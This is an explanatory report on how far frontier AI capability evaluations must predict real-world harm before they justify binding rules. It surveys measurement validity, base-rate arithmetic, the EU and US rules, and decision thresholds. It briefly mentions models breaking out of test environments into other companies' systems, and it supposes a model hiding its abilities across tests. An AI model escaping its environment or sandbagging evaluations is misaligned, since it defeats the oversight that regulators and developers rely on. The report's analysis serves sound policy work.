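# How much predictive validity an AI evaluation needs before it can trigger binding policy

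## What is predictive validity, and what can it tell a regulator?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Developers and government institutes test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon, and governments have started to attach legal duties to the results. A regulator may therefore have to decide, with one evaluation result on one model, whether to leave the developer alone or compel it to report, add safeguards, delay the release or stop.

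Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts an outcome measured later or elsewhere. An AI evaluation helps a regulator decide whether to trigger binding policy only so far as it forecasts outcomes outside the test, because the possible harm comes from what people do with the model, or what the model does, once it is in use. The idea comes from psychology and education, where researchers have argued for about a century over what conclusions a test score supports, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

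### The terms

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or can help a person do, in a stated domain. For example, evaluators might put a model in a simulated company network of 40 machines and count how many it takes over. A trigger is a result that brings a duty or restriction into force under a rule. A rule might forbid the release of any model that takes over at least 30 of the 40 machines until its developer adds safeguards. The criterion is the real-world outcome that the test is meant to predict, which here could be the number of companies that attackers break into with the model's help in the year after release.

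*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers get from such a test to a decision. Evaluators think through the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it can. If it can't, everyone treats the model as safe, though this step usually goes unstated. That inference holds only if a model that fails the proxy tasks is also unable to cause the harms they stand in for, and if the evaluators have drawn out the most the model can do.

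*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) defines reliability as the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. If the same model takes over 31 machines on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, whether it crosses a trigger set at 30 depends mostly on the day of the test. Language models can be erratic in this way. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews studies in which extra spaces, altered punctuation or reordered examples changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is the extreme, and some of the studies date from 2024, so current models may well be steadier, but a regulator would still want to see the results of repeat runs.

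A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The network test would lack it if the model's training data included a write-up of that exact network and the model recited the solution. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example that policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and a score on one set of problems is only an indicator of that. A test can also miss the ability altogether. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

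External validity is whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. A model that takes over an undefended simulated network might fail against a company whose staff watch for intruders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

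To establish the network test's predictive validity, somebody would have to score many models, wait, count the break-ins, and compare the counts with the scores. A test can have some of these properties without the others, and it could even predict well for a poor reason. Kearns found that model size dominates benchmark results so strongly that some published estimates of "capability" are stand-ins for size. Because bigger models do better at nearly everything, a network test with that flaw might forecast break-ins fairly well until somebody trained a small model specifically for hacking.

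### Validity belongs to a use

AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the testing profession's main reference work, defines validity in its chapter *Validity* as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. By this definition, an evaluation cannot simply be called valid or invalid, and the *Standards* rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that the same test can be used to decide who moves up a grade or which teachers are good.

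The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), had already argued that validity applies to the meaning of a score and to any action that this meaning implies. Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), added that more ambitious claims need more support, and that validating the interpretation behind a use does not validate the use itself.

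An example from the *Standards* illustrates Kane's last point. A school district tests children before kindergarten and turns away the low scorers. The scores may accurately predict how children will cope with kindergarten tasks, but the policy can still be a mistake, because the low scorers may be the children who would gain most from attending. An AI rule can go wrong in the same way. A test might correctly forecast that criminals would use a certain model, but banning that model might achieve nothing because they can download another one just as good.

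A test good enough for research may not be good enough to compel a company. A researcher who ranks ten models can tolerate a noisy score, since the claim is modest and the next paper can correct it. A regulator who blocks a release claims that the model is dangerous enough to justify the cost to its developer. The *Standards* allow the amount and quality of evidence to vary with the stakes, and they make whoever proposes a new use of a test responsible for validating it. An agency that writes a published research benchmark into a rule must therefore validate it for that purpose, which the benchmark's makers never claimed to have done.

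Some theorists define validity differently. Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a property of the test itself, which roughly means that differences in the ability must cause differences in the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the two accounts as complementary, while *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) defends the definition in the *Standards* because it makes interpretation and use one idea. The choice of definition matters little to a regulator. A test that makes a bad trigger can still be valid on Borsboom's account but is not valid for that use on Kane's, and under both accounts the regulator needs separate evidence for the trigger.

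### Two hundred models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator tests 200 models and already knows which 10 are dangerous. The base rate, the share of tested models that are dangerous, is therefore 5%. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the dangerous models, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it passes 90% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
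| Flagged | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Passed | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The 19 safe models that the test flags are false positives, and the one dangerous model that it passes is a false negative. The test is right about 9 of the 28 models it flags (32%) and 171 of the 172 it passes (99.4%).

The first of those percentages surprises most people, who expect a test with two scores of 90% to be right about nine flags in ten. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast screening, with 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a 1% base rate. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Physicians asked for that share often make the same mistake and give the sensitivity instead.

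The likelihood ratio separates what the test contributes from what the base rate contributes. It is how many times more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. The test flags a dangerous model with probability 0.90 and a safe one with probability 0.10, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. It passes a dangerous model with probability 0.10 and a safe one with probability 0.90, so the ratio for a pass is 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11.

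Multiplying the ratio by the odds of danger before the test gives the odds after it. With ten dangerous models and 190 safe ones, the starting odds are 1 to 19. A flag changes them to 9 to 19, a probability of 9 in 28, or 32% again. A pass changes them to 1 to 171, a probability of 1 in 172, or 0.6%. So for a regulator who starts at 5%, a flag raises the probability of danger about sixfold, and a pass cuts it to roughly a ninth.

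The 99.4% warrants some suspicion because dangerous models are rare in this example. A regulator who approved all 200 models without testing them would be right about 190, or 95%. That is higher overall accuracy than the test achieves, since the test is right about only 180, but the regulator would catch no dangerous models. A rule requiring "90% accuracy" from an evaluation would therefore set a threshold for the wrong quantity.

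The share of a test's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 200 models were dangerous, 90% of flags would be correct; if two were, about 8% would be. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) runs this calculation for an AI-essay detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its flags are correct 16% of the time when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% of the time when AI wrote half.

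How strong would a flag have to be? Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, answers this for the risk scores that American courts consult when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. If π is the base rate and α is the share of flags that should be right, then

required likelihood ratio = α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π.

At a 5% base rate, the ratio must reach 19 for half the flags to be right, and 171 for nine in ten to be right. With sensitivity held at 90%, the false alarms in the table would have to fall from 19 to 9 to meet the first target and to 1 to meet the second. Pollanen estimates that the courts' tools have a ratio of roughly 2 to 6 for violent re-arrest. Rescaling the scores cannot improve this, because the same people stay above the threshold. Courts therefore already use signals weaker than the imaginary test's in binding decisions, though Pollanen takes that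 as a reason to doubt the decisions.

Whether a flag that is right 32% of the time is good enough depends on what it triggers. Asking 19 developers of safe models to file a report is a small burden, but halting 19 safe models is a large one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same trade-off in rules on who must undergo an audit: a loose threshold burdens harmless companies, while a tight one leaves dangerous companies under-examined, and people disagree about which error they would rather accept. A regulator has to set the cut-off by weighing the harm from each error.

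### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Nobody can fill in that table for real models, because few frontier models exist, the worst outcomes have not occurred, and the models change every few months.

By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a common yardstick for a very large model. At a 5% base rate, one or two of the 33 would be dangerous, which is too few to estimate a test's sensitivity. Even ten would not be enough. If a test caught nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the same threshold by the end of 2028. The additional models will help less than their number suggests, because many will be related models from the same few developers,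 and a fixed threshold gradually stops marking the frontier.

Pollanen could take a base rate of 2% to 5% from arrest records. An AI regulator has no such records for an engineered epidemic or a crippled power grid, so someone has to estimate the base rate by judgement. Validating an evaluation against a more common harm, such as petty online fraud, could overstate its usefulness for these rare ones. In the courts, 20% to 30% of defendants are re-arrested for any offence, and Pollanen notes that validation studies often report results for such common outcomes, which makes the tools look more useful than they are for rare violence. Acting on a flag also removes evidence needed for validation, because once a regulator has blocked a model, nobody learns what it would have done.

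Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, had the cyber capabilities that the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. At that pace, a year-long study of a leading closed model's real-world effects would end after open-weight models had matched its cyber capabilities. The *Standards* let testers use evidence from earlier studies if those studies are numerous and resemble the new situation. But each new AI model is a new test-taker, and Lin points out that changing the test-taker changes what a score could mean. Barnett and Thiergart add that forecasts of future models' capabilities have no track record yet, and that there may be few generations of models in which to build one.

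Messick foresaw a similar problem, where small samples or a poor criterion rule out a direct study of prediction. Evaluators can then rely more on other evidence that the test measures the ability it claims to and that this ability matters for the outcome. They still need a compelling argument that the available evidence justifies the use, despite what is missing. For the network test, evaluators could check whether high-scoring models also break into networks they have never seen, including real ones whose owners have agreed to it, and whether real intruders depend on the skills the test exercises.

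## What must an evaluation show under current AI rules?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier AI law requires anyone to show that an evaluation predicts harm. An EU code of practice comes closest. It has developers address whether a test result holds outside the test, but they can do so by describing how the test differs from the real world.

Most of the rules start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than from an evaluation. A developer whose model exceeds a set amount of compute must evaluate it and report, and the developer's own results then largely determine which safeguards the model gets. Government evaluations matter most for decisions to delay or withdraw a model. The EU already has powers to do this, but in the United States such powers have only been proposed in bills.

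### Why compute comes first

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. For the usual kind of language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the Act's heavier duties apply. Anyone can do this sum on paper months before there is a model to test.

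Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, arguing roughly that compute tends to rise with capability, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold, and California adopted the same number after President Trump revoked the order.

Training compute is a poor guide to what a given model can do in a particular field. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a large one's outputs, or improve a finished model without adding training compute by letting it work longer on each question. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict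 which abilities will appear at which scale. Biden's order partly accounted for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They say it should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve notification and testing, and should not determine safeguards by itself. A hypothetical example shows how even a weak predictor can be useful as a filter. If developers released 10,000 models in a year and 10 were dangerous, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 9 dangerous models and 999 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. If a compute threshold first cut the field to 200 models, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, the same test would flag about 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and about 30% of its flags would be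 right.

The filter misses one of the ten dangerous models because that model is too small, so nobody tests it. The filter also flags 191 safe models. That is tolerable when flagged models face only paperwork and a round of testing, but a threshold that blocked releases would stop all 191 safe models along with the nine dangerous ones.

### What sets off the EU's duties

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission.

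Under the EU AI Act, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the size threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as benchmark results, training data and the number of business users. Capability evaluations can therefore support a decision in either direction, but the Act does not set a standard for how well they must predict.

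Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Article doesn't set a score at which any particular safeguard becomes compulsory.

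The Commission can go further under three other Articles:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation.
- Article 93 lets it require the developer to mitigate a risk when its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

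Of the rules in force, Article 93 comes closest to a binding trigger based on a government evaluation. "Substantiated" must mean more than a hunch, but the Act does not define it as an error rate or a probability of harm. The wording on withdrawal is even looser, requiring only that it be necessary and appropriate. A developer that objected to an order would presumably challenge the evaluation behind it, and the Commission would have to defend that evaluation without a statutory definition of a good one.

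The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the start of enforcement for models already on the market.

### What the Code of Practice means by validity

The AI Act leaves the details of a good evaluation to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that Article 55 covers. Following it helps a developer demonstrate compliance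 with the Act, but according to the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence.

A developer that signs the Code writes a framework that sets its own risk tiers, explains why it set them where it did, and lists the safeguards each tier would require. Before release, it carries out a full risk assessment. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it should not go ahead until the risk is acceptable. An evaluation can therefore delay a release under the Code, but the developer chooses the test, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. The Commission's AI Office can read the unredacted framework.

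For the full assessment, the Code requires evaluations to have three properties, which its glossary defines:

- **Internal validity** is the extent to which the evidence is true of the test setting and does not come from flaws in the method. Developers can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs and precautions that keep test questions out of the training data.
- **External validity** is the extent to which the results are suitably calibrated to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test environment.
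- **Reproducibility** is the ability to get consistent results with the same data, methods, code and conditions. Successful repetition by an outside party is one way to show it.

The definition of external validity comes close to requiring prediction. But external validity "may be shown by", for example, documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is, so no study of later outcomes is necessary.

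For the simulated network of 40 machines, evaluators could report that nobody was defending it and that they tried three network layouts. A regulator could infer from this that the test probably overstates what the model would do against a defended company, but could not tell whether the model would break into half as many companies as the score suggests or almost none. The definition also covers only the model's behaviour, while the harm depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet.

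The Code's defenders can reasonably reply that the methods in the glossary are only examples, and Samwald and colleagues say that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If good evaluators start checking their tests against outcomes, the AI Office could come to expect it from everyone. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data, and a strict demand for predictive evidence could leave developers free to ignore those risks. Still, the present wording lets a developer claim to have shown external validity without ever having compared a score with an outcome.

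The Code asks developers to run "lighter-touch" tests at points they set in advance, such as a stage of training or a wider release, but exempts these tests from the standards for full evaluations. This is sensible for frequent checks that use few resources, and a full assessment must take place before release anyway. The exemption matters more after release, when a light test may help decide whether a model already in use needs another full assessment.

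One requirement does produce forecasts whose accuracy the AI Office could check after a few years. Each developer must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, giving a range of dates or a probability distribution. But these estimates predict how the developer will classify its own models, so accurate estimates would not show that the tiers track real harm.

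### What the American states ask

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they choose safeguards in response. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators.

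SB 53 is unusually exact about the outcome that matters. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore supplies a criterion for judging predictive validity, but it does not require developers to provide evidence that their assessments predict that outcome.

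The law can still turn a developer's own test into a binding trigger. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises extra safeguards for any model that takes control of 30 of the 40 machines in a test, that promise is enforceable whether or not the test is any good. This gives developers a reason to write vague thresholds, because it is hard to prove that a developer broke a promise merely to "consider" a result.

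*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains why a law might begin this way. Policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence, which government bodies can then check and policymakers can use when writing later rules. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Researchers could compare published test results with these incident reports to study how well the tests predict harm. But there are so few developers and catastrophes that it may be a long time before researchers can learn much about the worst harms from the reports. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

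New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires much the same: a published framework, summaries of assessments and quick incident reports. The legislature first passed a version that would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. An evaluation could have stopped a release under the ban, though courts would have had to decide how strong the evidence needed to be.

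The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third in Illinois and finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on published frameworks in state and international rules. Publishing test results at least lets other people find out if a developer's test is poor.

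### Federal testing without a federal law

The federal government has started to test models before release, officially on a voluntary basis. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, with a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

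This is a government evaluation with a cut-off, but the order says that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The scheme may be less voluntary in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

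Keeping a cyber benchmark secret prevents developers from training models on its questions and attackers from learning from them. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs on trust in institutions alone. A compromise would be to let cleared outside experts audit the benchmark.

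On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The agreement leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law.

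The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the audits themselves. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without learning whether any of those tests predict harm.

### What finding would let Washington block a model?

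Three bills would let the federal government block dangerous AI models, but none of them is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It came out of a broader project, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grew with the size of the developer, independent audits, and one national standard in place of differing state rules. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. It relies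 on independent organisations to verify models and, as Hashim and colleagues point out, contains no binding federal safety standards. The government could therefore block a dangerous model even though no fixed federal standard defines what counts as failing.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the verification. If nobody has a convincing test for some danger, a regulator that must be satisfied of safety can refuse every model, whereas it would struggle to block any if it had to prove danger. The bill would therefore depend heavily on how far a passing result can be trusted.

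The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says that the draft also includes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

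The emergency power may depend least on evaluations. Jacobs supports the bill by citing models that have broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. If a model is already doing that, the government can act on what it has seen, and the predictive validity of a benchmark hardly matters. The ordinary power to block a release is harder to use well, because an unreleased model has caused little or no harm outside the company, so the case against it must rest mostly on tests.

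SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. To enforce such a limit, evaluators would need a scale that can compare this year's model with next year's, which is hard to build from tests that quickly become too easy for new models. The draft would also let the government limit the inputs to development instead, and compute is the obvious input to measure. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would take effect almost immediately.

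Senate negotiators had worked on a similar idea earlier in the autumn. Their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Legislators use words such as "dangerous" and "unsafe" to describe the outcome they fear, without specifying how probable it must be or which test results would be enough to establish it. Under any of these bills, the regulator would have to decide both in its standards or case by case, and developers would have good reason to contest its decisions.

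The UK and Australia have legislated less. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, so a worrying result does not by itself legally require anyone to act. Australia's AI legislation is still a proposal.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Trigger | Consequence | Validity evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 (in force) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate, mitigate, report incidents, secure the model | State-of-the-art protocols; no evidence of prediction |
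| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 (in force) | Commission evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | Mitigate; the Commission may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate | The concern must be substantiated; no set error rate |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer's own finding that a risk is unacceptable | Add safeguards and reassess before going ahead | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility; documentation can suffice for external validity |
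| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ training operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it, summarise assessments, report incidents | Disclosure of methods and results; no evidence of prediction |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Disclosure; no evidence of prediction |
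| Executive order of June 2026 (voluntary for developers) | Score above a threshold on a classified cyber benchmark | Government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No public standard |
| White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | A company's signature | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | An auditor's view on whether the controls work |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Finding that a model is dangerous | Government may block the model | No binding federal safety standards |
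| MONITOR Act (bill) | Plan to release an advanced model | No release without approval | Left largely to the new regulator's evaluation system |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Failure to meet government standards, unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger | Blocked release or emergency halt | Left largely to standards that the government would write |

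## How do the costs of false alarms and misses set the threshold?

The bills in Congress would let a regulator block a "dangerous" model without stating how probable the danger has to be. In decision theory, that threshold depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to restrict a safe one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should restrict a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times worse, a probability of 1% is enough.

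### The rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the regulator knows, including the test result. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (restricting a safe model) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (releasing a dangerous one). Restricting is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The regulator should restrict when

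p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In odds, the same condition is p / (1 − p) > 1/L, where L is the loss ratio, C_FN / C_FP.

The cost of a miss, C_FN, includes only the harm that the restriction would have prevented, minus the restriction's own cost. It is therefore small, even for a dangerous model, if criminals can easily get an equally capable one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives this rule for AI releases and calculates how strong a clean test result must be. If the odds of danger before the test are O₀, a clean result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most 1 / (L × O₀). With L = 100 and even odds (O₀ = 1), the ratio must be at most 0.01, so a clean result must be at least 100 times more probable from a safe model than from a dangerous one. Kaur wants evaluators to publish L and O₀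 with each result, which would let readers who disagree with either number redo the calculation.

### When does a test change the decision?

In the 200-model example, with a base rate of 5%, the odds that a model was dangerous were 9 to 19 if the imaginary test flagged it and 1 to 171 if it passed. Restricting a flagged model is worthwhile only if 9/19 is more than 1/L, so L must be above about 2.1. For restricting a model that passed to be worthwhile, L must be above 171.

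The test is therefore useful only when L is between about 2.1 and 171. The regulator should release even flagged models if L is lower, and restrict even models that pass if L is higher. The table below shows the total cost of three policies for all 200 models, counting each needless restriction as 1 and each miss as L.

| L | Restrict if danger is more probable than | Release all | Follow the test | Restrict all | Cheapest policy |
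|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 20 | 190 | Release all |
| 10 | 9.1% | 100 | 29 | 190 | Follow the test |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 119 | 190 | Follow the test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,019 | 190 | Restrict all |

The regulator should follow the test at both L = 10 and L = 100, but for different reasons. Without a test, the better policy is to release every model if L is below 19 and to restrict every model if L is above 19. So at L = 10 a developer can release its model unless someone produces evidence that it is dangerous, while at L = 100, where misses are worse, the developer cannot release it until someone produces evidence that it is safe.

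As L rises, restricting a model takes weaker evidence and releasing one takes stronger evidence. At L = 1, a flag must be right more than half the time to justify a restriction. At this base rate, that takes a likelihood ratio above 19, and the imaginary test's ratio is only 9. To justify a release at L = 1,000, a pass needs a ratio below 0.019. With specificity still at 90%, the test would have to catch more than 98.3% of dangerous models. Passing two tests as good as the imaginary one would also justify a release, because it would lower the odds of danger to 1 in 1,539, but only if the tests fail independently. They might not, because a model that hid its abilities in one test would probably hide them in the other.

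For a given test, the top of the useful range is a fixed multiple of the bottom. That multiple is the likelihood ratio of a flag divided by that of a pass, which is 81 here. A better test widens the range, while changing the base rate multiplies both ends by the same factor. At a base rate of 1%, the imaginary test is useful for values of L from 11 to 891.

### The rule in medicine

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out this rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold probability as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. B/H is the same quantity as the loss ratio.

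Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added diagnostic tests, which can carry risks of their own. The doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is improbable enough, treat without further testing if it is probable enough, and test only in between. For the imaginary AI test at L = 10, testing is worthwhile at base rates from 1.1% to 47%, ignoring the burden of testing itself. Evaluations take staff and computing time and can delay a release, so the range is narrower in practice. This is another argument for using a filter that takes little effort to apply, such as training compute, to decide which models to test.

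Doctors have not used the threshold model much. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have usually looked implausibly different from the ones doctors act on. One possible reason is double counting. With recurrent blood clots, for example, a new clot is both the disease being diagnosed and the outcome treatment is meant to prevent, so its probability can enter the calculation twice.

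AI regulators could easily make a similar mistake with the probability of harm. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it could guide a terrorist through making a weapon, and each dangerous model released has a 1% chance of being used to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected cost of releasing one is then $1 billion, so a regulator who sets L at $100 billion overstates it a hundredfold. That figure would be right only if "dangerous" meant that the disaster will happen, but then p would be 100 times smaller.

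A regulator that can't say directly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can infer it from a choice. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) treats the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment as evidence of how the patient weighs the two errors. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A regulator could likewise ask how many models it would be willing to hold back to stop one dangerous one. If the answer is 20, 19 of them safe, then it regards a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so L is 19.

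Decision-curve analysis scores a test by its net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) / L.

At L = 10, the imaginary test scores 0.0355. Across 200 models, that is as good as catching seven of the ten dangerous ones with no false alarms. Restricting no models scores 0, and restricting all of them scores −0.045. An analyst repeats the calculation for every plausible L and plots a curve for each policy. People who disagree about L can then see whether they also disagree about what to do. In the prostate example, using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy is better than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker, except for doctors who would operate at a risk below 2% or 3%.

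### How severity changes the tolerable error rate

Drug approval is the most thoroughly worked-out example of setting a regulator's error rates according to the costs of errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally allows a 2.5% chance that a trial will make an ineffective drug look effective. A positive trial leads to approval, so a false positive in a drug trial lets a bad product out, as a false negative does in an AI evaluation.

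*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the false-positive rate that would minimise total expected harm to patients for 25 of the deadliest diseases. For pancreatic cancer the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times what the FDA allows. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the FDA's limit.

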